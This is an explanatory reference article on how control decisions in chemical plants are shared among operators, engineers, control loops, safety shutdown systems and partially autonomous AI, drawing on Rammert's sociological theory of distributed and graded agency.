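# Distributed Agency Between Operators and Partially Autonomous AI in Industrial Process Control

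## How a process plant is run and where AI enters

Industrial process control keeps a chemical plant, refinery or similar works at the temperatures, pressures, flows and levels at which it makes its product safely. Automatic controllers have done most of this work for decades, supervised by operators, the people on shift who monitor and adjust the process. Plants now also use AI systems, some of which recommend changes for the operator to carry out, while others make the changes themselves. When the feed to a reactor goes up because an AI proposed or made the change, who decided? One family of answers is called "distributed agency", meaning that several contributors, human and technical, share a single action. Any answer has to start from how a plant runs without AI, because people, rules and equipment already share much of the decision-making.

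### Feedback loops and recipes

In a continuous process, raw material flows in and product flows out without a break, and the aim is mostly to hold conditions steady. In a batch process, the plant fills a vessel, runs the reaction, empties the vessel and starts again. Makers of pharmaceuticals and speciality chemicals often use batch processes. In a semi-batch process, feed keeps entering the vessel while the reaction runs, and the product comes out at the end.

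All of these depend on the control loop, which NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute, breaks into three parts. A sensor measures something, say a temperature. A controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, the target value that it tries to hold. An actuator, usually a valve, then changes a flow. The sensor measures the result, and the cycle repeats. Most controllers in the chemical industry calculate the valve position with some version of one formula, the PID rule (for proportional, integral and differential):

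u = u₀ + K_P·e + K_I·Σe·Δt + K_D·(de/dt)

Here u is the controller's output, u₀ is the output that would hold the process steady in normal conditions, and e is the gap between measurement and setpoint. The first correction responds to the present gap, the second to the gap accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. An engineer chooses the three K values. Brandner and Lucia (2025) point out in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* that most plants leave out the third correction. They also note that nothing in the formula refers to a maximum temperature. An engineer can respect such a limit only indirectly, by careful tuning.

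A setpoint can come from another control loop instead of a person. In cascade control, which is common on reactors, the operator chooses the target reactor temperature. A slow outer loop monitors the actual temperature and calculates a setpoint for the cooling jacket, which a faster inner loop works to maintain.

Batch plants add a recipe on top of the control loops. In Brandner and Lucia's example, the recipe for a tank is to start the feed pump at a certain rate, wait until the level reaches a certain height, stop the pump and wait, open the outlet valve by a certain percentage, and wait until the level has fallen. The recipe fixes the order of the steps, leaving only a few numbers to set, such as the pump rate and the valve opening. Experts usually choose these from experience and by trial and error.

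### From basic control to emergency shutdown

The loops together make up the basic process control system, the lowest of several control functions and the fastest to respond in normal operation. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) reports that basic control works on a timescale of seconds, while the economic optimisation at the top runs every few hours or days.

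That top function, real-time optimisation, calculates which setpoints would bring the best yield or profit. A model predictive controller often sits between it and the basic loops. At each step, this program uses a mathematical model of the process to find the sequence of future moves that minimises its objective function while keeping every predicted state within the limits. Engineers write this condition as g(x, u) ≤ 0, where x is the state of the plant and u the moves. The controller applies only the first move, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. In the version that Brandner and Lucia simulated, the prediction covers 30 steps of 30 seconds, or 15 minutes. Unlike the PID rule, this method handles limits explicitly, but the accuracy of its model limits how well it performs.

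Eventually a disturbance, worn equipment or a failed analyser breaks the assumptions behind these automatic functions. The plant then falls back on alarms, manual moves by operators or emergency shutdown, as Alhazmi (2026) describes in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*.

An alarm alerts the operator to a condition that needs timely action or assessment. Neither the alarm nor acknowledging it changes the process. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated plant with 22 alarms and set the limits so that each warning comes before the corresponding protective limit. A single broken pump may set off several alarms at once, so the alarm list does not by itself identify the fault.

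Operators have to diagnose faults because, as Vyas and Mercangöz explain, basic control keeps normal operation steady and the safety system guards against specified dangers, but neither necessarily picks the right remedy for a fault. The remedy may be to start a standby pump when one fails, or to run the whole plant more slowly when a heat exchanger deteriorates. The operator has to read the alarms, work out the cause, weigh the possible moves and act before the process reaches a shutdown limit. Safety engineers typically assume that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, according to *Control systems*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a plant may claim a failure rate of one in a hundred at best.

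The operator is backed up by a safety instrumented system, separate equipment that shuts the process down or makes it safe when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Keeping this equipment separate reduces the failures that would disable basic control and protection together, according to the 61508 Association (2017), an industry group for this kind of engineering. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* treats the relevant international standard, IEC 61511, as accepted good practice for major-hazard sites.

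Separate layers of protection can make accidents much rarer. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, describes the usual way to estimate accident frequency, layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of an initial fault by the chance that each layer fails when needed. Suppose a cooling fault happens once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten and the shutdown system fails one time in a hundred (the first and last figures are only for illustration). An accident would then happen once in 10,000 years. But this calculation holds only if the layers fail independently. If one faulty sensor feeds the controller, the alarm and the shutdown system, all three can fail at the same time, and accidents will be far more frequent than calculated.

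The simulated plant of Vyas and Mercangöz also has an explicit order of authority. Basic control issues a command, which the operator, or an AI in the operator's place, can change by moving a setpoint or starting a pump. The safety system can then overrule both. The reactor runs at about 63 °C, and the setpoint may move only between 52 and 67 °C. At 75 °C the safety system stops the heating and starts emergency cooling, regardless of what the operator or AI has requested. Even that command may have no effect if the valve is stuck, and HSE notes that actuators are frequently the least reliable part of a shutdown.

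### Operators, engineers and managers

Operators run the plant hour by hour from a control room, moving setpoints and responding to alarms. Process engineers work on a longer timescale, tuning the controllers, writing the recipes and looking for better yields. Process safety engineers study what could go wrong and specify the safeguards. Plant managers set production targets, staffing and budgets. NIST expects site management and senior executives to answer for any safety incident that a cyber incident causes. Engineers and operators may well disagree about how much freedom an AI should have.

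### Fixed rules and partial autonomy

The label "AI" doesn't reliably distinguish new technology from old, because some sources apply it to systems that plants have used for a long time. Wen counts basic control, alarms and safety systems as applications of AI. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies from six other countries, has a category for AI without machine learning. That category includes ladder logic, the simple if-then programs of industrial controllers.

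A more useful distinction is between automation that follows fixed rules and partially autonomous systems. A PID loop follows fixed rules. Given the same settings and sequence of measurements, it produces the same valve position, and an engineer could check the calculation by hand. A shutdown at a fixed temperature is simpler still. A partially autonomous system selects or carries out some control moves itself, either by choosing among options or by applying what it has learned from data. People set its limits and can intervene. A model predictive controller is a borderline case. It probably counts as partially autonomous because it chooses among many possible moves, but it learns nothing and optimizes an objective that engineers have fully specified.

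Machine learning can enter process control at different points. Brandner and Lucia tested two of them on a simulated semi-batch reactor that makes a polymer. In the first, a learning program set the feed and the cooling-water temperatures directly. Only 58 of the 288 versions they trained finished all 50 test batches, and the best of those still broke a process limit in about 1.5% of the states it passed through. In the second, the program could only fill in the 14 numbers of an existing recipe, and ordinary PID loops handled the rest of the control. The best of these programs broke no limits in the test batches and finished on average more than an hour sooner than a hand-tuned recipe. The comparison covers only one simulated reactor, but it suggests that where learning enters can matter as much as the learning method.

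Alhazmi's design puts a large reasoning model (a language model that works through intermediate steps before answering) above the basic control loops of a simulated plant. The model runs when an alarm sounds and at least every two hours. It may change nine setpoints within bounds, switch on loops that engineers have prepared, start one of four approved procedures (such as cutting production by a quarter), order a shutdown or do nothing. It cannot move a valve directly. A separate program checks each proposal against fixed limits. For setpoint and loop changes, the program also simulates the next six hours before allowing the change.

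Designs like this are recent. In December 2025, CISA still described language models as typical of business networks and placed predictive models closer to the process, where they detect failing equipment or give operators recommendations. HSE's guidance from the era of expert systems called direct control by a learning system "novel".

### Advisory mode and closed-loop mode

An AI system can run in advisory or closed-loop mode, regardless of how it reaches its results. In advisory mode, the system recommends a move and a person carries it out or refuses it. In closed-loop mode, the system carries out its own moves on the process while people supervise. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) makes a similar distinction in laboratory chemistry, using "advisory" only for systems whose human users select and execute every action, and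 "closed-loop" for those that run experiments themselves within a predefined safe domain.

In this report, "closed-loop mode" always means that the AI's output goes to the process without waiting for a person. Control engineers and NIST use "closed loop" for any feedback loop, including one run by a plain PID controller with no AI.

The same software can run in either mode. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, distinguishes capability, what an AI can do, from authority, what people allow it to change. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues that the risk comes from authority. Most industrial AI still only advises, by Koelemij's account, though some plants already let it act. CISA similarly distinguishes passive from active systems and urges caution with the active ones, because a problem can grow before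 the operator notices it. Koelemij would also bar any AI from both optimising and protecting a process. The arithmetic of protection layers supports that rule, because an AI with access to both the feed rate and the shutdown limit could defeat two layers with one mistake.

### An illustrative reactor

A simple imaginary reactor, with invented temperatures, illustrates the two modes. Feed flows in continuously and reacts, giving off heat. Cooling water in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away, and a basic control loop adjusts the water valve to hold the reactor at its normal 80 °C. An alarm sounds at 90 °C. At 95 °C the safety instrumented system, which has its own temperature sensor, shuts off the feed and starts emergency cooling.

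Reactions that give off heat are hard to control because a hotter mixture usually reacts faster and so heats itself further. HSE warns that losing a single supporting service may start a runaway reaction. For instance, if the stirrer loses its blades, heat passes to the cooling jacket more slowly, but a sensor on the stirrer's shaft still shows a normal speed.

The AI in this example deals only with the feed rate. More feed means more product, but also more heat. Suppose the AI calculates that the reactor can take 5% more feed. In advisory mode, this figure appears on the operator's screen, and the feed rate stays the same unless the operator enters the new setpoint. In closed-loop mode, the AI enters the setpoint itself, within a range the engineers have fixed, and the operator can override it by canceling the change or entering a different setpoint.

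After that, the two cases are the same. The basic loop opens the water valve further to hold 80 °C. If the cooling cannot keep up, the temperature rises. An alarm sounds at 90 °C, and the operator has until 95 °C to find the cause and cut the feed. At 95 °C the shutdown happens automatically, and the AI cannot change that limit or delay the shutdown in either mode.

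## Whether a control system can be said to act

Engineers say that the optimiser raised the feed or that the shutdown system tripped the reactor, though if pressed, most would probably call this a manner of speaking. The German sociologist Werner Rammert, in *Where the action is* (2008), thinks it is a manner of speaking for some machines and a fair description of others. He defines "agency" as the capacity to contribute to an action, and holds that some machines have it, in varying levels and degrees. If he is right, a truthful answer to who made a decision can include a program; otherwise, naming the program is shorthand for a decision by the engineers who built it or the operator who let it run.

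### Acting and functioning

In *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and Action", 2002), Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer summarize an old view: humans act, while machines only function. Rammert attacks this view, though it has considerable merit. He traces it to two definitions, which together imply that people make rules and machines follow them. The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that moral autonomy distinguishes human action, since people are subject to outside forces but can also give themselves the rules they act by. Franz Reuleaux, a theorist of mechanical engineering, defined a machine as a set of forced movements.

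A PID loop fits Reuleaux's definition of a machine about as well as a steam engine does. An engineer chose the gains, and nothing in the loop can revise them. For a plant that runs entirely on basic control, the old division, in which operators and engineers act and equipment functions, is clear and sensible.

Rammert objects to using the division to study how technology changes and what follows in practice, though he grants that it may help to keep questions of morality apart from questions of cause. His argument, made partly with Schulz-Schaeffer, rests on one claim about people, one about machines and one about definitions.

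Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer argue that people function much more than the division allows. They point to inherited behaviour in biology, unconscious drives in psychology and unintended social structures in sociology. Rammert adds that only five per cent of people's activities would count as actions with reflected intentions. The rest, he says, follow practical reasons that people could give if asked, or routines that often lack even those. He refers here to the sociologist Jean-Claude Kaufmann but reports no measurement, so the figure deserves little weight.

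Rammert is right that people often act from routine. An operator who acknowledges the fortieth alarm of a shift with the same keystroke as the other thirty-nine is hardly weighing alternatives. But this doesn't show that any machine acts as a person does, which Rammert also needs to show. He notes himself that people switch to reflection when something irritates them or goes wrong, and the operator keeps that ability even while following a routine.

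That makes the claim about machines carry most of the load. Rammert follows technology under five headings from the engineering literature (motion, working on things, sensing, processing information and communicating) and finds more self-activity under each. The clearest illustration is a car brake that Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer describe. Pressure on the pedal no longer goes straight to the wheels. An on-board computer first compares the car's speed and weight with the friction at all four wheels, within hundredths of a second, and then issues a different command that prevents a skid. The designers have fixed the result they want, but not the steps that lead to it. A model predictive controller has the same structure, since it takes a target from the operator and calculates its own sequence of moves. (That comparison is this reference's; neither author discusses process plants.)

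Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer object to definitions that settle in advance whether machines can act. If "action" means the intended behaviour of a conscious human being, no observation of a machine, however capable, could count for or against its acting. They object equally to theorists who define every object as an actor. They want a concept of action that leaves the question open, to be answered case by case.

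This demand is reasonable, though a critic could say that Rammert also settles the question by definition, but in the machines' favour. Whether this criticism is fair depends on where he sets the thresholds.

### Five steps for technical objects

Rammert first offers a scale for technical objects alone. The last column below is this reference's addition.

| Step | Meaning | Rammert's examples | Example from a plant |
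|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Something outside moves it completely | Hammer, punch card | Hand-operated valve |
| Semi-active | It moves itself in one respect | Machine tool, record player | Pump motor at fixed speed |
| Re-active | It has a feedback loop | Adaptive heating system | PID loop on the cooling water |
| Pro-active | Its programs activate themselves | Car stabilisation, help agent | Model predictive controller |
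| Co-operative | Its parts are distributed and coordinate themselves | Mobile robots, smart home | Optimisers of neighbouring units that adjust to each other's forecasts |

Brakes exist at every level of the scale. The simplest brake is a mechanical tool. Adding a small motor makes it semi-active, and adding a feedback measurement makes it re-active. Rammert calls the brakes on modern high-speed trains pro-active because they start by themselves after monitoring and computing critical data about the train and its surroundings. If the brakes at different wheels also communicate, they form a co-operative system.

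Rammert concedes that the word "agency" yields no new insight on the first two steps of his scale, "or even three", because mechanical vocabulary is sufficient there. Talk of agency makes sense only when the parts of a system can behave in more than one fixed way, interaction changes what they do, and some of them search for information to select their next move. By his account, then, the word is unnecessary for a PID loop, and the old division still holds for most refinery equipment.

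The shutdown system is harder to place on Rammert's scale. On the illustrative reactor, it compares a measurement with a limit and starts without any command at 95 °C. The wording that classes train brakes as pro-active also covers this system. Yet it can do only one thing, and it would be odd to say that it decides anything. The scale treats starting by itself and having options as one property, but in a plant a system can have the first without the second. Rammert presents the scale only as a first step and admits that an object's place on it depends on how precisely one describes the equipment.

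### Causality, contingency and intentionality

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's 2002 model distinguishes options from effects and applies to both people and machines. They returned to it in a 2023 chapter in English, which Schrape's *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action* (2025) takes as its starting point.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer draw on the British sociologist Anthony Giddens. For Giddens, an actor makes a difference to an existing state of affairs, could have acted differently at any point, and can usually explain the action if asked. Giddens meant these as features of a single concept. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer turn them into three levels, and say openly that this goes against his intention. Their reason is that the single concept caused difficulties for Giddens, for instance over whether action must always be intentional (he denied it). These difficulties disappear if not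 every feature matters in every situation.

At the level of causality, agency means bringing about a change, so a cash machine counting out money exercises it just as a bank clerk does. The degree of agency at this level depends on how lasting the change is, from a brief disturbance to a permanent restructuring of the situation.

Contingency adds the ability to act differently. A customer who suddenly wants a smaller sum in small notes can expect the clerk to adapt, while the simple cash machine of 2002 carried on with its program. For Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, this ability includes both responding to new circumstances instead of repeating a program or stopping, and changing one's own behaviour so that others cannot easily predict it. At the low end of this level, a system selects among a few given alternatives, as in the if-else structure of ordinary software. At the high end, it generates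 the alternatives itself, and Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer list learning agents, evolutionary algorithms and neural networks as examples.

Intentionality adds a vocabulary of goals, beliefs and reasons for controlling behaviour, interpreting it, or both. It comes in degrees, from an observer ascribing a simple disposition ("it wants to keep the room warm") to a system using a complex vocabulary of this kind to steer and coordinate its behaviour.

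A further proposed rule for choosing the level is that where people would judge a human being's conduct only by its effect, they should hold a machine to no higher standard. This is fair within limits, but the result depends heavily on how one describes the situation. For example, people may judge a cashier counting out banknotes only by whether the amount is correct, but if one of the notes is forged, what the cashier knew or intended also matters.

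The model takes its lowest level, and little else, from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Latour counted anything that changes a state of affairs as an actor. His best-known example is the mechanical door closer, which replaced porters and forced people to pass through at the right moment. He advised working out what a thing does by imagining what others would have to do without it. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer accept this as an account of causality but do not think the analysis should stop there. Latour's term "actor" covers both a door closer and a program that selects among responses, so it does not show that only the program could have done something else.

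### Four controllers and an operator

The classifications that follow are this reference's own application of the model.

A simple controller, such as the loop that holds the reactor at 80 °C, belongs to Rammert's level of causality because its output varies with the temperature but it has no alternatives to compare. Its effect is slight, since the next correction can undo the last one. The shutdown system ranks higher within the same level because stopping a reactor is much harder to reverse. The equipment that can override the plant's other controls therefore has a strong effect and almost no freedom, as a safety engineer would want.

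A model-based optimiser reaches contingency, the ability to act otherwise, because it selects among many possible moves. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer count even if-else software, so by "otherwise" they must mean a different response to different circumstances. The optimiser meets this standard even though the same measurements always lead to the same move. The standard is far weaker than free will, but they seem content with it.

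Schrape says that a door closer cannot choose but software-controlled systems can, which may be too weak a test for contingency. Taken literally, it would put a shutdown rule on the level of contingency when the rule runs as software, and on the level of causality when an engineer wires the same rule into a relay. Contingency seems better reserved for systems that compare alternatives before issuing one. The optimiser does this, but the shutdown rule does not in either form.

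A learning controller ranks higher within the model's contingency level because engineers have not specified its responses in advance. Brandner and Lucia's two programs show the range within that level. One had to find its own way of running a batch, while the other only filled in a recipe. The recipe-filling program did better, so a higher rank in the model does not imply better performance.

The ranking may also depend on when the learning happens. If engineers freeze a program after training, it applies a fixed rule from then on, and one could argue that the part running in the plant ranks no higher than the optimiser. The model does not settle this. For the operator, it probably matters more that a learned rule, frozen or not, is hard to predict from outside, which is the other side of contingency.

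A language-model agent supervising the reactor might propose 5% more feed and add that the cooling has spare capacity. Because it has given an explanation, it seems to have Giddens's most demanding feature. It is harder to tell whether the explanation is connected to how the agent produced the proposal. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer were thinking of a different kind of program, the BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent. Its designers define certain stored items as beliefs, goals or commitments, and these terms matter to how the program runs because the algorithm treats each kind differently. It keeps a goal until the goal is reached or proves unreachable, and it keeps a commitment until it has fulfilled it or the other party releases it.

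The reason a language model gives for a proposal may not describe what produced it. Suppose an agent proposes a figure of 5% and cites spare cooling capacity. Engineers could test this explanation by telling the agent that the spare capacity is gone. If the agent still proposes 5%, the spare capacity did not determine the figure, and only a charitable observer would place the agent at the level of intentionality.

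The degrees also need not increase together. The reasoning model in Alhazmi's design works in words, but engineers have limited it to a short list of permitted changes. An optimiser that produces no explanations may be able to make a far wider range of changes.

An operator who hears the 90 °C alarm may carry out the written response, such as cutting the feed by a fifth and waiting, without further thought. Rammert insists that human agency is not always at its highest possible level, and in this case it isn't. Only the effect of the step counts, and a program could produce the same effect. The optimiser, which compared many moves before issuing one, shows a higher level of agency here than the operator.

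That ranking is less harsh on the operator than it sounds, because it applies to a performance at one moment. If the temperature keeps rising after the cut, the same operator can wonder whether the stirrer has lost its blades, distrust the sensor on the shaft and abandon the procedure. The optimiser can do this only if someone has built the possibility into its model. Rammert knows that people can change levels in this way, but he grades only what they are doing, not what they could do next. This is a serious gap for a control room, since plants employ operators largely to step in when routine fails.

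### Rival accounts

Latour's followers would say that Rammert has conceded too much. Harbers (2005), in *Inside the Politics of Technology*, describes the core of Latour's actor-network theory as a radical symmetry between human and nonhuman actors. He uses the crash of a Dutch F-16 in Hengelo to show the problem with drawing any fixed boundary between them. Suspicion fell on the pilot, on a ground radar that was out of service for maintenance, and on birds. A year later an official report traced the crash to a metal pin that had snapped in the engine, but it remained unclear whether the fault lay in production or design, and so who was to blame. Harbers argues that people draw the line between human and technical causes only afterwards, and redraw it each time they tell the story.

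The crash supports Rammert's refusal to fix the line in advance, but it also shows that the flat concept misses a distinction needed to learn from the accident. Both the pin and the pilot made a difference to the outcome, but only the pilot could have done otherwise, by flying straight on instead of turning back.

A defender of Latour can answer that grading agency by options and reasons again measures it against humans, which Latour set out to avoid. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer reply that his own case studies give the impression that the theory forces the finding, because its vocabulary only allows objects to be described as actors. Ochs sides with them, using the graded model to separate the kinds of agency in a fitness app. In a plant, engineers have to decide which equipment needs an override, so the distinctions seem worth giving up Latour's symmetrical treatment of humans and objects.

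The same volume contains a chapter by the philosopher Philip Brey called "Artifacts as Social Agents". The word "social" is useful because an object can shape how people deal with one another without choosing anything. For example, an alarm screen that always lists the feed alarms first will influence what two operators discuss first. In the three-level model, this influence counts as causality, perhaps to a high degree if it changes working habits for years. One can therefore accept artifacts as social agents in this sense and still deny that most of them have any options.

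Harry Collins, a sociologist, and Martin Kusch, a philosopher, attack from the other direction. As Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer report their argument, behaviour is observable bodily movement, action is intended behaviour, and machines "can merely behave". People carry out some actions in the same way every time, and Collins and Kusch call these mimeomorphic. A machine can imitate them by reproducing the movement. Polymorphic actions vary with their social meaning, and copying the movement does not reproduce them. Opening a valve by 10% would be mimeomorphic. Deciding whether a strange reading justifies waking the plant manager would be polymorphic. (The plant examples are this reference's.)

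Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer answer that the theory's premise already implies that machines do not act, so no investigation could have shown otherwise. They also find the dichotomy too rigid for intermediate cases, such as a program that identifies features of a situation and adapts to them. The first objection counters the claim that machines never act, but not the theory's more useful prediction about which tasks machines can take over. Language models cast doubt on that prediction because they produce text that varies with the occasion, which is close to what Collins and Kusch meant by polymorphic. Collins and Kusch could still say that the models draw on a vast record of people acting polymorphically and that the understanding remains with the people, but that would no longer be a claim about what machines can do.

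The anthropologist Lucy Suchman raises the difficulty that seems most serious for industrial plants. Her video studies, which Schrape recounts, showed even highly educated people, including Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, struggling with a photocopier. She concluded that using a machine is a complex interaction in a particular situation, which nobody can fully plan in advance. She was especially interested in how unequal the two sides were. The copier could register pressed buttons and opened covers, but not what the users said, saw or misunderstood, and the users had to guess its state from its displays. In later work Suchman accepted that people and machines shape each other, but she denied that they do so on equal terms.

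Rammert's model allows contributors to be unequal, because they can stand on different levels, and Rammert includes sensitivity to context among the five aspects of technical change. But the levels rank contributors by their options and reasons, not by their access to the situation, which matters a great deal in a plant. A controller works from its instruments, while an operator can also hear a pump labouring or telephone a colleague standing next to it. A program that compares thousands of moves could therefore rank high on contingency even if its instruments had not detected that the reactor's stirrer stopped mixing an hour ago.

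### Having an intention and having one ascribed

Much of the disagreement comes from the level of intentionality, where "intentionality" can mean three things: an observer may describe a system in terms of goals, a program may use representations of goals to control its own behaviour, or a being may consciously want something. Rammert relies on the first two meanings. He does not claim that machines consciously want anything, and says that a chess program cannot literally intend to win.

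The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. The AI pioneer John McCarthy showed that this works even for a thermostat, which one can consistently describe as believing that the room is too cold. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham, whom Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer quote, replied that the exercise "does not buy us anything", since everyone understands a thermostat well enough without it. Such language is useful when a full mechanical description would be too long to use. On this view, an intention is partly a convenience for the person making the prediction, and an operator may reasonably speak of what the optimiser "is trying to do".

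Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer go further and argue that human action rests on ascription too. People infer one another's intentions from outward signs, and societies keep changing the rules for doing so. German criminal law, for instance, did not recognise until the 1970s that a mental illness without an organic cause can remove guilt. Once a convention has settled, people experience the ascribed quality as an observable property of the actor. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer suggest that the same could happen with machines.

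Rammert illustrates ascription with a twitch of the eye, which may be a reflex or the start of a flirtation. An onlooker can tell which only from the other person's response and the first person's reply to it. Krummheuer found something similar between people and machines in three video recordings. The participants treated a device as a communication partner, an active part of what they were doing, or an opponent, and its status could change during a single activity.

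All this makes a good case that ascription is a real social process worth studying, but a poor case that agency is nothing more than ascription. In experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, which Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer describe, people played a competitive game in which a symbol marked one computer as part of their own team and another as part of the rival team. The two computers behaved identically, yet people found their supposed teammate more helpful. Since an ascription can be plainly wrong, there must be facts about the machine that it gets wrong. A crew's sense that the optimiser is "on our side" is evidence about the crew, so someone has to read the optimiser's objective function to find out what it will do when yield and safety margin conflict.

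The program's own use of goals gives Rammert stronger grounds for saying that it acts. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer say that belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents actually possess the ability to act intentionally, at least in the sense that they control and communicate their behaviour through a vocabulary of intentions. With that qualification, an engineer can investigate the claim by testing whether changing the represented goal changes the behaviour, without settling whether machines have minds. A plain optimiser would also pass this test, because its moves change when someone rewrites its objective, but it cannot communicate that objective. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer sensibly require both control and communication.

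### The debate after language models

Rammert continued the programme in *Doing Things with Words and Things* (2024), which compares technical acts with speech acts. It distinguishes the efficacy that people experience in material forces from the efficacy they ascribe when they speak of means and ends. *Distributed agency & digital technology* (Rammert, 2025) presents his approach to how autonomy and control are "distributed and attributed" as a successor to actor-network theory. Its case studies include air traffic control, autonomous driving, video surveillance and expert systems.

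Schrape makes the most specific change to the model, dividing contingency into two levels, one for selecting among given courses of action and one for generating new ones. This helps with plants because it ranks a controller that works out its own sequence of moves above one that selects from Alhazmi's list of approved procedures. He also adds a top level, cognitive transfer, for relating knowledge across contexts and time. His example is John Boyd Dunlop, who developed the air-filled bicycle tyre after years of working with rubber as a veterinarian. Control room operators do something similar when they recognise a fault they have seen in a different unit at another plant.

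In March 2025 Schrape placed generative AI at the level of generating new courses of action, and thought that chatbots might be capable of intentional action to some extent within particular settings. He saw publicly known systems as limited on the top two levels. AI has advanced a long way since then, so his assessment of those models doesn't show the limits of current systems, though the levels themselves are less likely to become outdated.

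Language models have mainly changed the value of an explanation as evidence. In the 1970s, the medical expert system MYCIN could already answer questions about how it had reached a conclusion by citing the rules it had applied. Engineers later gave BDI agents a small, hand-coded vocabulary of intentions with defined meanings. A language model learns the entire human vocabulary of intentions from text and will give a fluent reason for almost any action. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Schrape quotes, complained in 2023 that such models are good at "saying what an answer should sound like". Schrape notes that it is hardly possible to reconstruct how a neural network arrived at its output, even with considerable effort.

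In process control, a language-model agent ranks higher in the three-level model than an optimiser, but it is harder to check. An engineer with the optimiser's model, its objective and the measurements can recompute why it raised the feed, even though it offers no reasons. The engineer cannot do this for the reasons a language-model agent gives, however well they are written. Suchman warned in 2023, in a passage that Schrape cites, against talk that mystifies the agency of AI, and a persuasive explanation on an operator's screen is a likely place for that to happen.

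Some authors now doubt that agency should be assessed one machine at a time. Kropp and Renner treat "co-agency" as a property of the whole configuration of humans and machines, not of any single member. If they are right, one cannot tell whether the optimiser acts without also describing the operator who can override it, the engineers who set its range and the shutdown system it cannot alter.

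## How one action is shared among people, machines and programs

How much a description of shared action has to include depends on what counts as one action. Rammert calls this the question of the adequate unit of action, and most people answer it without noticing when they say that the clerk hands over the banknotes or the pilot flies the plane. He thinks these answers cut a piece out of a longer stream of activities and credit it to one author. Descartes gets the credit for "I think, therefore I am", but few people would know the sentence if he hadn't written it down and printers and professors hadn't spread it. Naming Descartes alone is a useful shortcut for teaching, but it leaves out too much for anyone investigating how a result came about, such as an engineer looking into a bad feed change.

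### Who flies the tourists to Tenerife

In a thought experiment, Rammert asks who or what is flying when an Airbus takes tourists to Tenerife. The candidates on board are the pilot, co-pilot and radio operator (people), the engines, rudder and radio (machines), and the autopilot and navigation software (programs). On the ground, flight controllers use radar, and a tourist office uses a booking machine with reservation software. The more distant candidates are the airline and the aviation industry, with their technology, research plans and infrastructure roadmaps.

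Rammert accepts that the pilot knows the destination, can consider alternatives, has command and can answer for the flight, but finds one person too small a unit to count as the one flying the plane. Some accidents have depended on what the pilot and co-pilot, or the pilot and a controller, said to each other. The people flying the plane are therefore at least a team, and perhaps a scattered group in the air and on the ground. But the airline planned the flight. It chose the route and the departure time, and it needed more than 200 paying passengers for the trip to happen at all, so the crew look like people carrying out the airline's action.

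The autopilot is a better candidate for what flies the plane than the engines and rudder, which engineers might name. For most of the flight, the autopilot measures and corrects height, speed and direction, and the automatic landing system sometimes even limits the pilot's ability to intervene. Rammert gives the engineers' answer little weight because calling an engine an agent merely for its causal effects explains nothing new.

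*Technik als verteilte Aktion* ("Technology as Distributed Action"; Rammert, 2002), an earlier German version of the argument, also attributes part of the flight to the people who had previously laid out the air routes, written the navigation programs, trained the crew and maintained the aircraft.

Rammert rejects each of these answers, including the airline and the technical system as a whole, because each treats the other contributors as background. This is the first step in his account of distributed agency, in which an action has many loci, or places where someone or something contributes to it. He is persuasive about the pilot, but the airline is a harder case because it already includes crews, aircraft and booking software, so "the airline" could be a legal name for all the contributors together. Rammert would presumably reply that sociologists who call a company an actor mean an organisation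 of people that owns its equipment.

### Interaction, intra-activity and interactivity

Rammert distinguishes three kinds of relation by who or what takes part. "Interaction" is between people, as when a pilot talks to a controller. "Intra-activity" is between technical agents, as when navigation software passes a course to the autopilot. "Interactivity" is between people and technical agents, as when the pilot corrects the autopilot.

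The names are easy to confuse, but they help an investigator decide when to examine the machinery's inner workings. If the technical parts have little agency and are rigidly connected, the investigator can treat them as one device. If they have options and are loosely connected, the investigator has to follow what passes between them, because it affects what users experience. Rammert doesn't apply this to a plant, but by the same reasoning nobody needs a second-by-second account of how a flow controller positions its valve. However, where the optimisers of two neighbouring units respond to each other's forecasts, an operator who can see only one optimiser may find its moves baffling.

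People also relate to objects in different ways. A person uses a hammer directly but has to give a programmable machine instructions. Some programs also ask questions, make offers or adapt to the user, a relation Rammert calls "interactive-communicative". An operator who types in a setpoint is giving an instruction. The relation becomes interactive-communicative when the operator queries a recommended 5% increase and the program returns a different figure that takes the cooling into account.

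### The hybrid constellation

In the second step, Rammert gives his own answer to the Tenerife question. The tourists reach the island through a "hybrid constellation", the mix of people, machines and programs that together carry out the action. He includes in the constellation how the activities connect and how much agency each contributor has in the situation, as well as the contributors themselves.

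He also restricts the idea to advanced technology. It applies when human, mechanical and programmed activities are so closely knit that separating them makes little sense, when the action needs a great many other contributors, and when programs carry out delegated tasks in open systems where they could act in more than one way. It doesn't apply to a carpenter with a hammer. A reactor with an AI controlling its feed meets the first two conditions fairly easily but the third only in part, since most plants are far from open systems.

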